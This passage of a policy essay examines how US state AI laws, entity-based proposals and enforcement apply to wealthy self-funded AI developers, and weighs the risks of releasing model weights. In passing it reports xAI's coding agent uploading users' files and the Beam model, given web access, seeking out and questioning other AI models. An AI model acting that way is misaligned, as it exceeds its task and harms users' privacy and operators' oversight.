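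### Counting the founder's other companies

The revenue test includes some of the founder's other businesses. All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries. If the founder controls both the laboratory and a retail chain with $600 million in sales, the chain's sales count and the laboratory has the heavier duties from the start. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so five wealthy people who fund a laboratory together might count as one controlling person.

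The rule works well for xAI because SpaceX describes the mergers of Musk's companies as transactions between entities under common control. xAI would have counted as large no matter how little Grok earned.

The revenue test works badly for a founder who has sold a company and holds the proceeds in cash, because a fortune isn't revenue. It also works badly for a founder whose fortune is a minority stake in a big listed firm, because none of the three laws defines control. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reads the term "affiliates" in California's law as "potentially including major investors". On that reading, almost any start-up with a large corporate backer would count as large. But the text refers only to control, and a founder who owns a tenth of a giant company could argue that they don't control it.

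California's lawmakers chose the revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they seem to have treated revenue as a sign of resources. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a large developer so that it covers "well-resourced" ones. A laboratory funded by its owner's fortune is well resourced, so the department may recommend closing this gap in the definition, though it can't change the definition itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General do so by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

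The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also requires the California Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Revenue is hard for outsiders to verify when the founder's companies are private.

A founder who never releases the model has the fewest duties. A developer must report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover developers anywhere in the world whose models people in those states can use. But nobody in New York can use a model that stays on a private cluster in Tennessee, and New York's Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The summaries of internal risk would be the most useful documents about such a model, but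 only large developers have to send them.

The fixed compute thresholds also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. At the utilisation used above, Grok 4 took about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice the states' threshold. If the compute needed to match it falls tenfold a year, an equally capable model could be trained below the states' threshold within a year and below the European one within two. The laws would still cover new frontier models, but someone could match Grok 4 without being covered. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the states' threshold would cover many more models and still miss those that match dangerous ones with less compute.

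### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the company instead of using a compute threshold. Its sample wording covers "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The wording has no revenue test and applies before a model exists.

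This suits a self-funded laboratory much better, but it would not cover the founder in the worked example, who spends exactly $1 billion, because the wording requires more than that. The founder could also avoid coverage by spreading the spending over two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the figure illustrative and would let lawmakers vary it. A $200 million threshold, for example, would have covered Z.ai, for which Denain and Wu found $216 million of research compute in one year, but not MiniMax, with $141 million.

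Their main reason for the change is that compute has become a poor measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Reasoning models also improve when they get more computing time to answer each question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Training compute is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include the compute that generated synthetic data, or a failed run that restarted from a saved copy. Developers have an incentive to choose the method that keeps them under the threshold.

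If the law were based on dangerous capabilities instead, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Some risks also don't come from any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to vet new staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. An approved drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American law often regulates the financial firm itself. They expect attempts to avoid such regulation by splitting research among subsidiaries to fail, because courts already know how to treat linked companies as one. Banking regulators use tests of common control, and labour law treats closely linked employers as a single enterprise. They also think such attempts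 would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier companies.

They are less sure about companies behind the frontier. A rule for the biggest spenders would be inadequate if cheap models could help many people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. They would put money into making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Their approach would therefore cover a rich owner without revenue, but not a small group that trains a capable model cheaply.

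A spending test is also hard to check from outside. Satellites can show a data centre's cooling, but only a regulator with the power to demand accounts can see a private owner's payroll and research contracts. Combining a spending test with a compute test would help. A law could apply to anyone who crosses either threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider several combinations of this kind.

### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

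The AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so xAI's gas turbines are a better test of whether officials and courts can make a rich owner follow the rules. According to ServerNews, the company used a loophole in the Clean Air Act to run up to 35 turbines in Memphis for a year without a permit. In 2025 regulators permitted it to run 15 of them until 2027.

The larger dispute is over the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company, alleging that it had installed and run 57 turbines there without getting the permits that federal and state law require. The NAACP also says the plant releases large amounts of nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde, which harm people's health.

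In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, arguing that Grok, running at Colossus 2, "supports mission-critical operations" (Morales, 2026, *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*). The court rejected the department's request in the autumn and later rejected xAI's own. It has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

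Mississippi took separate action over stormwater permits. In October, SpaceXAI said the state's environment department had sent one of the company's subsidiaries a notice alleging that the subsidiary started building at three sites before a stormwater runoff permit covered them. The state proposed fines of up to $25,000 a day, about $6.1 million in total. The company said it was cooperating.

SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.6 billion between July and September, which is about $3.4 million an hour, so it earns the proposed fines in under two hours. A fine discourages a company only if

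probability of paying × size of fine > profit from breaking the rule

Suppose that skipping a permit lets a company open a site a month earlier, and that the site earns the $920 million a month that Google pays SpaceX for chips. If the company has a 50% chance of having to pay a fine, the fine would have to exceed $1.84 billion to deter it, before subtracting the site's running costs from its earnings. That is about 600 times the largest fine under New York's RAISE Act. This assumes the company cares only about money, while a well-run company also obeys the law out of habit or to protect its name. But it suggests that million-dollar fines would do little to deter a company in a hurry.

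An injunction is a bigger threat, because a court that ruled against the company could order it to shut the turbines down. So far the dispute hasn't slowed construction. Musk has announced two more sites in Southaven, with about 420,000 Nvidia accelerators in total, and expected the sites to open in November and December.

The case is good evidence that courts can resist a rich owner even when the federal government takes the owner's side. It got that far only because the NAACP could sue without waiting for a regulator. The New York and Illinois AI laws give private groups no right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the fines. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for harm their models later cause. If the turbines had instead breached a frontier safety policy, the case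 would have depended on one elected official deciding to sue.

### Votes, directors and the stock market

At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board, and his ten-vote shares, called Class B, let him choose most of the directors. If one person owns a fraction f of all the shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else owns ordinary ones, that person's share of the votes is

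votes = 10f ÷ (1 + 9f)

If a holder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the holder needs only one eleventh of the shares, about 9%, for half the votes. Musk's reported share of the votes is 85.1%, though SpaceX left the percentage blank in its filing of 1 June. At the same ratio, a holder would need about 36% of the shares to have that many votes.

The Class B holders elect a majority of the directors by themselves, so Musk would keep choosing most of the board as long as he held most of the Class B votes, even if he lost his majority of the combined votes. While he has that combined majority, he also elects the remaining directors.

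SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade, and it said in its filing that it intends to use the exemptions this allows. Nasdaq doesn't require such a company to have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate board members. The company still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

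Going public forced SpaceX to publish much more than a private laboratory would. It has to report its results every quarter and disclose its dealings with its own executives, the main risks to the business and any customer that provides more than a tenth of its revenue. Most of the reliable figures on xAI's spending come from these filings. But securities law protects investors, so it requires a company to disclose a dangerous-capability test only if the result matters to the share price. An owner who keeps a company private doesn't even have to publish its accounts.

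The New York and Illinois laws require a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one must name only those with an interest of 50% or more. Neither law specifies whether "interest" means shares or votes. If it means shares, a public company wouldn't have to name an owner with 36% of the shares and 85% of the votes. Stock market filings would reveal that owner anyway, so this gap in the disclosure rules matters little for SpaceX.

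The rules for staff complaints deal with powerful owners more carefully. California and Illinois require a large developer to let safety staff report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses one of those officers or directors, the company doesn't have to share the complaint with that person, though an owner could still hear about it in other ways.

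### Suppliers and customers

An owner who rents computing power depends on a cloud provider that could ask questions or switch off the machines, but the state laws don't require it to do either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or use other developers' models don't count as frontier developers, so a cloud provider has no duty under New York's Act to report a customer's training run.

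In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. The proposal would not have applied to an American founder renting chips at home, because it concerned foreign customers.

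When the wealthy owner supplies the computing capacity, other developers depend on the owner. Agreements made in May 2026 gave Anthropic use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's sites, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. The minimum term was six months, and Musk said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the capacity back if its own needs grew. Such a supplier can put pressure on a more cautious developer but faces little pressure itself, apart from the loss of rent.

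Nvidia is probably the biggest outside influence on a well-funded laboratory, since no other company makes enough advanced chips to replace it. But Nvidia has invested in xAI and has a commercial reason to keep selling, so it would probably refuse a rich customer only if a government told it to.

### The accord, the FTC and Congress

Federal oversight was mostly voluntary in late 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including xAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

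A board committee is a weak check on an owner who controls the company. An external auditor is more useful if the owner can't limit what the auditor sees. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, although Anthropic can redact some confidential information. A newcomer that hasn't signed the accord has made no promise.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents from companies whether or not they have signed an agreement. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating AI laboratories across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The commission is better placed to act against a company that misled customers than against one that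 secretly trained a dangerous model.

Democrats plan bills on independent testing and corporate liability when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK, citing Reuters. Anthropic has proposed its own draft, which would let the government intervene in narrowly defined cases of imminent high risk. Liability would matter most for an owner with a fortune to lose. Independent testing would help with secret projects only if the law required tests before a developer used a model internally.

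### What sanctions and lawsuits did to spyware companies

Commercial spyware is a useful comparison because a few private companies sell hacking tools that only intelligence services used to have. The best known is Israel's NSO Group, whose Pegasus program can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for fighting crime and terrorism.

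WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 devices. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. A California jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. That autumn a group of American investors bought control of NSO.

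In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian personally. He founded the Intellexa group, which is behind the Predator spyware. The sanctions froze any property he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. Security researchers were still finding Predator in use the following year.

These measures raised costs, cut off suppliers and led to one court order that protects a great many people. But they took years, came after the harm and didn't end the trade. WhatsApp could afford six years of litigation because Meta owns it, and few victims of a careless AI developer would have that kind of backing.

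The same measures could hurt a frontier developer more. A spyware company needs a small team of skilled programmers and ordinary servers, while a frontier developer needs new chips every year. Nearly all of those chips come from American designers, so an Entity List entry would cripple a developer outside the United States. American owners are harder to restrict this way because the list is mainly for foreign companies. The government may also be their customer, and sales to governments help explain why the spyware trade survived.

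### What a state can reach

The owner of a frontier training programme has a great deal that a state can seize or inspect. Nobody can move a site like Colossus 2 quickly, a court could freeze the owner's shares, and investigators could question the staff. Prosecutors can also charge the owner personally, as they did Sam Bankman-Fried.

Regulators have also restrained Musk personally. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors with a tweet about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegation, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for at least three years. He remained chief executive, and the fine was a small part of his fortune.

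Money also lets an owner choose which courts and officials to deal with. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, though the state's supreme court later reversed the decision. Within weeks of the first ruling, Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas. Developers can also choose where to build data centres, and towns and states compete to attract them. California, New York and Illinois can set conditions for selling to their residents, but an owner who doesn't need customers can stay out of those markets.

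Fines and lawsuits work best against carelessness and haste, because a company can weigh the penalty against the cost of a precaution. They work less well against an owner who is convinced that somebody worse will build the same system first. To restrain that owner, a government needs the power to stop the work beforehand, which state laws barely provide. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses and owners, and the requirement includes no test of whether the model is safe. In the Illinois senate's version, a developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the cost of running the scheme.

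## What this means for releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone can copy them, run them on private hardware and retrain them, and the developer can no longer see what users do or cut them off. People who could never afford to train a dangerous model can still download one, which is the main reason for holding weights back. But some individuals and firms can afford to train one, and a common argument is that withholding weights is futile because they will build their own models and the restriction will burden only everyone else.

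The futility argument takes its premise from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, but is a cruder version of their case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the cost of training a state-of-the-art model "insignificant" for well-funded organisations and states. This is one of their reasons for opposing nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open weights. They add that the know-how is already widespread and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost.

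"Insignificant" is an exaggeration, because few billionaires could pay for a frontier programme. Of nine well-funded companies that tried to reach the frontier, only Meta was level with the leaders in November 2026. xAI had caught up in August but had fallen behind again. Even if every billionaire could train a frontier model, withholding weights would not be futile, because most of the people who might misuse a released model are not billionaires.

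### Who gains from a release

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. For one type of actor, a rough way to write it is

added attacks = N × w × (s₁ − s₀)

N is the number of people or groups of that type who could use the model, w is the fraction who want to cause serious harm, and s₀ and s₁ are their chances of success without and with the release. The total is the sum over all types of actor.

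The futility argument amounts to the claim that s₁ and s₀ are nearly equal for the rich. Suppose that 94 people could pay for a frontier programme, that one in 10,000 of them is malicious, and that a release raises a malicious one's chance of a successful attack from 10% to 12%. The release then adds about 0.0002 expected attacks. Suppose also that ten million ordinary people could run the model, that one in a million is malicious, and that the release raises a malicious one's chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. That adds 0.02 expected attacks, about a hundred times as many. These figures are invented, and a rich attacker might do more damage per attack, but the rich would have to be far more malicious or destructive to make up for being so few.

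Most past attackers had little money. Zhang sorts them into five tiers by what they spent: under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, and over $10 million. The bottom tier includes the 2010 stabbing of a British MP, which cost at most $75. Nearly all the forty European plots fall in the two lowest tiers, and the September 11 attacks fall in the third. The fourth covers the Conti ransomware gang's campaigns and the cost of retraining an open model on a large scale for malicious purposes.

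Running a model costs much less than training one. According to Matsuoka, a model the size of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, or roughly ten H100 chips. Renting those chips costs about $20 an hour at the market rate Epoch AI used for Grok 4, or $3,400 for a week of continuous use. Most of the forty plots had budgets of roughly that size.

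| Actor | Money available | Could it train a frontier model? | What it gains from a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice or lone attacker | Usually under $50,000 | No | The most: a capable model with no monitoring, bans or lasting refusals |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Rarely above $10 million | No | A great deal: a model it can retrain in private |
| Wealthy individual | Billions of dollars | A few could, if researchers joined and suppliers sold | Time and secrecy |
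| Private firm | Thousands to billions of dollars | A handful do, and most could not | A cheap starting point, but little for firms already at the frontier |
| State | Millions to hundreds of billions of dollars | The richest could | Little for the leaders, much for poorer states |

A March 2026 trial that Zhang describes supports the first row. Novices with access to several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only an internet search. Making a pathogen is much harder than answering questions because it takes practical laboratory skill, so the trial probably overstates what a novice could do. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices building weapons. Those safeguards rely on refusing requests and monitoring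 for misuse, but someone who downloads a model can remove the refusals and run it unmonitored.

A released model could give criminal groups expertise they lack. One of Zhang's example profiles is a gang of five who want money quickly, have moderate funds and know AI tools fairly well, but know little about their targets. Another is a radicalised microbiology graduate with a university laboratory and less than $1,000, who already has the knowledge and might use a model mainly for planning.

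The $69 million that Aum Shinrikyo spent on sarin would not pay for a frontier training run, but it would cover retraining an open model to match the previous frontier, which Matsuoka estimates costs a little under $40 million. A group with Aum's budget could therefore come close to the frontier only if someone else had released a good model to start from. Zhang's top tier starts at $10 million, so it includes both such a cult and a frontier laboratory. A release would help the cult a great deal and the laboratory very little, so a tier boundary around $500 million would make the scheme more useful for release decisions.

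Released weights would help even a malicious billionaire. Training a frontier model requires recruiting researchers, buying chips from a supplier who knows who is buying, and running a site whose cooling equipment is visible to satellites. This took xAI two years. Someone who downloads a model can run it on ten chips in a rented rack, with no staff who might ask questions. The argument that withholding weights is futile works best for rich actors who don't mind being watched, and they are the least worrying ones.

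### Compared with what?

The answer also depends on what people can already download. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested how well the model could troubleshoot biology experiments and supply practical know-how. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Two Chinese open models did about as well, so the release added little to what was already available. According to Zhang, the researchers still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

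Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release but a poor one for a series. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. Yet ten releases that each raise the chance of a successful attack by 5% together raise it by 63%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with an internet search, would show the total increase.

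Company policies describe attackers vaguely, which also makes their reports of marginal risk hard to compare. Two companies can report the marginal risk of similar models and mean different things, because one assumed the attacker was an undergraduate and the other assumed a state laboratory.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument than futility. They think safeguards inside a model are a weak defence against misuse, whether or not the weights are public, because the harm usually depends on context the model lacks. Someone who wants to trick a company's employee into revealing a password might ask a model for a persuasive email, and the request alone doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Defences outside the model, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training, work better. For biological weapons, they recommend checks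 on people who buy dangerous materials.

They also think that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If a country relies on keeping models scarce, a single leak or a cheaper training method leaves it with no other protection. Scarcity also means that many products depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. And it keeps defenders from using powerful models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

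Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Most of the measures they propose would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and money for defensive research. They put open releases in a separate group because these would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the measures in that group cautiously and being ready to change course.

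The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no such bottleneck and that open models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Keeping capable models scarce would require governments to control which models companies may release and perhaps what research they may publish.

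The nuclear comparison also supports the other side. Sastry and colleagues point out that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, even though North Korea built a bomb partly through illegal supply networks. The controls failed to stop a determined state but may still have helped keep the weapon from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI, proposing that rival states cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors, as they did with fissile material. Rich states would run the controls, so their ability to train models is not an objection to the plan.

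Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are a physical bottleneck, and a closed developer can refuse or monitor users. Publishing the weights gives up both protections, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no scarce material like uranium limits the use of a published model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that nonproliferation won't last. She notes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. But she thinks opponents of nonproliferation stop too early, because showing that restrictions won't work doesn't reduce the danger. She proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which to build defences.

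Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same in their 2026 essay and want any months gained to be used to build resilience. The remaining disagreement is whether a few months of delay are worth restricting everyone, which depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can fix a flaw in days, although hospitals and power companies may take months to install the fix. Screening all orders for synthetic DNA needs new laws or agreements among suppliers and could take years.

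Experts also disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders, because these tools have been free for years and defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

The weakest part of the resilience case is that governments have mostly not done the work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which they think the American federal government is bad at. They treat this as a reason to improve government, but it is also a reason to delay releases, because the defences are mostly not in place. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their first essay, disputes the essay's claims that advanced AI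 will spread slowly and that society can give low priority to risks that still look speculative. If the reply is right, defenders will have less time to prepare than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

### When a wealthy owner releases the weights

A rich owner might misuse a private model, but could also do harm unintentionally by publishing its weights. Other people could then use the model without paying to train it.

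Stability AI is the earliest well-known example. Its founder, the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, said he initially funded it with his own money. The company supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that academics in Munich and the start-up Runway had helped to develop. Mostaque put the cost of training at about $600,000. Stability AI published the weights in August 2022, when OpenAI was still using a waiting list to limit access to its rival system, DALL-E 2.

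Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by changing a little code. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version after removing much of the sexual material from its training data. Some users complained and stayed with the first version, which the company could not withdraw. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse imagery, reported that offenders were using open image models to make this imagery on their own computers.

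The partners disagreed about when to release. In October 2022 Runway published an updated version while Stability AI was still holding it back. Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to remove it, then withdrew the request. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because several parties could each have published the weights and the one most willing to do so decided for all of them.

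The unilateralist's curse applies better to releasing weights than to training models, because the harm from published weights is nearly the same whoever publishes them, while the harm from training a model depends on who holds it afterwards. If ten developers have models with the same dangerous capability and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing its weights, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

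Musk's company xAI has released model weights twice. It published Grok-1 in March 2024, days after Musk announced the plan on X and a few weeks after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, which he said included openness. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In July 2026 xAI published the program code of its coding agent, Grok Build, which doesn't lower the cost of getting a frontier model. According to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*, the company did so to rebuild trust after users found the agent uploading their files.

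Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, published a much stronger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date. It runs on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails. That may deter casual users, but people with the weights can retrain the model.

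Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers, is funded by investors rather than one rich owner. By October 2026 it had raised about $4.7 billion and signed computing contracts worth over $7 billion with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). Its first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters. Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (2026) reports that the company published the weights on 16 October, along with its methods for the later stages of training.

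Those later stages were expensive. Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). At the roughly $11.50 per chip-hour that Google pays SpaceX, this would have cost about $80 million, more than Aum Shinrikyo's whole sarin programme. Anyone can now use the model for free and study how Reflection trained it.

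When Beam had web access, it also began to look for other AI models online and ask them questions, which an operator would want to watch. A company that runs Beam on its own servers can log this, but Reflection can't see what other people's copies do.

Such releases make commercial sense. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes how a company can give away one product to raise demand for another that it sells. Linux is free, but Android and much of the cloud-computing business are built on it. Nvidia, which has invested in Reflection, sells more chips if more people run their own models, and SpaceX rents chips to Reflection. This gives such owners a reason to release strong models whatever the risk to others, even if they don't want to cause harm.

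Most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Alexander is neutral too. He expects open releases to prove unsustainable in the long run and doesn't think a ban is worth the political effort now. He also points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so closed developers don't have it under control either.

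### How far open models are behind

Withholding any one model would achieve little if open models were level with closed ones. Epoch AI has estimated that open models lag by six months to a year, a range that Zhang says the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* repeated. Narayanan and Kapoor put the lag at a few months at most. The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, beat it on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. But Kimi K3 did not get nearly as far as the leading American models in the simulated network attack that government testers ran in July 2026. Open models seem to catch up faster on standard tests than on long, difficult tasks, which matter more for misuse.

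Chinese companies led in open models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Beam was well behind the best Chinese models. It scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, while Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6. On a software engineering test, it scored 44.4 to DeepSeek's 74.2. Reflection published these figures, and Mynavi News noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified the company's own results. If the figures are right, an attacker with access to the Chinese models would have gained little from Beam.

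The risk from a wealthy owner's release therefore depends mostly on its timing. Grok 2.5 was about a year old when xAI published its weights, and stronger open models were already available, so the release probably added little risk. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 was level with the best closed models on Artificial Analysis' index. If SpaceX had published Grok 4.6's weights that month, the lag between closed and open models would have fallen almost to zero, and defenders would have lost whatever time it gave them.

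A developer could avoid this by releasing only models that other open models already match. But if every developer followed this rule, nobody would release a more capable open model, and open models would fall further behind closed ones. That would slow independent research and give companies with closed models more power, so the rule makes most sense for specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make pathogens. Developers could release other models freely and let trusted defenders use the riskier ones first.

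No authority in the United States requires a model to pass a safety test before its weights are released, though California, New York and Illinois require reports and safety policies. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have described restricting frontier releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it. At Meta and SpaceX, the decision therefore rests with the company, and in practice with the one person who controls it.
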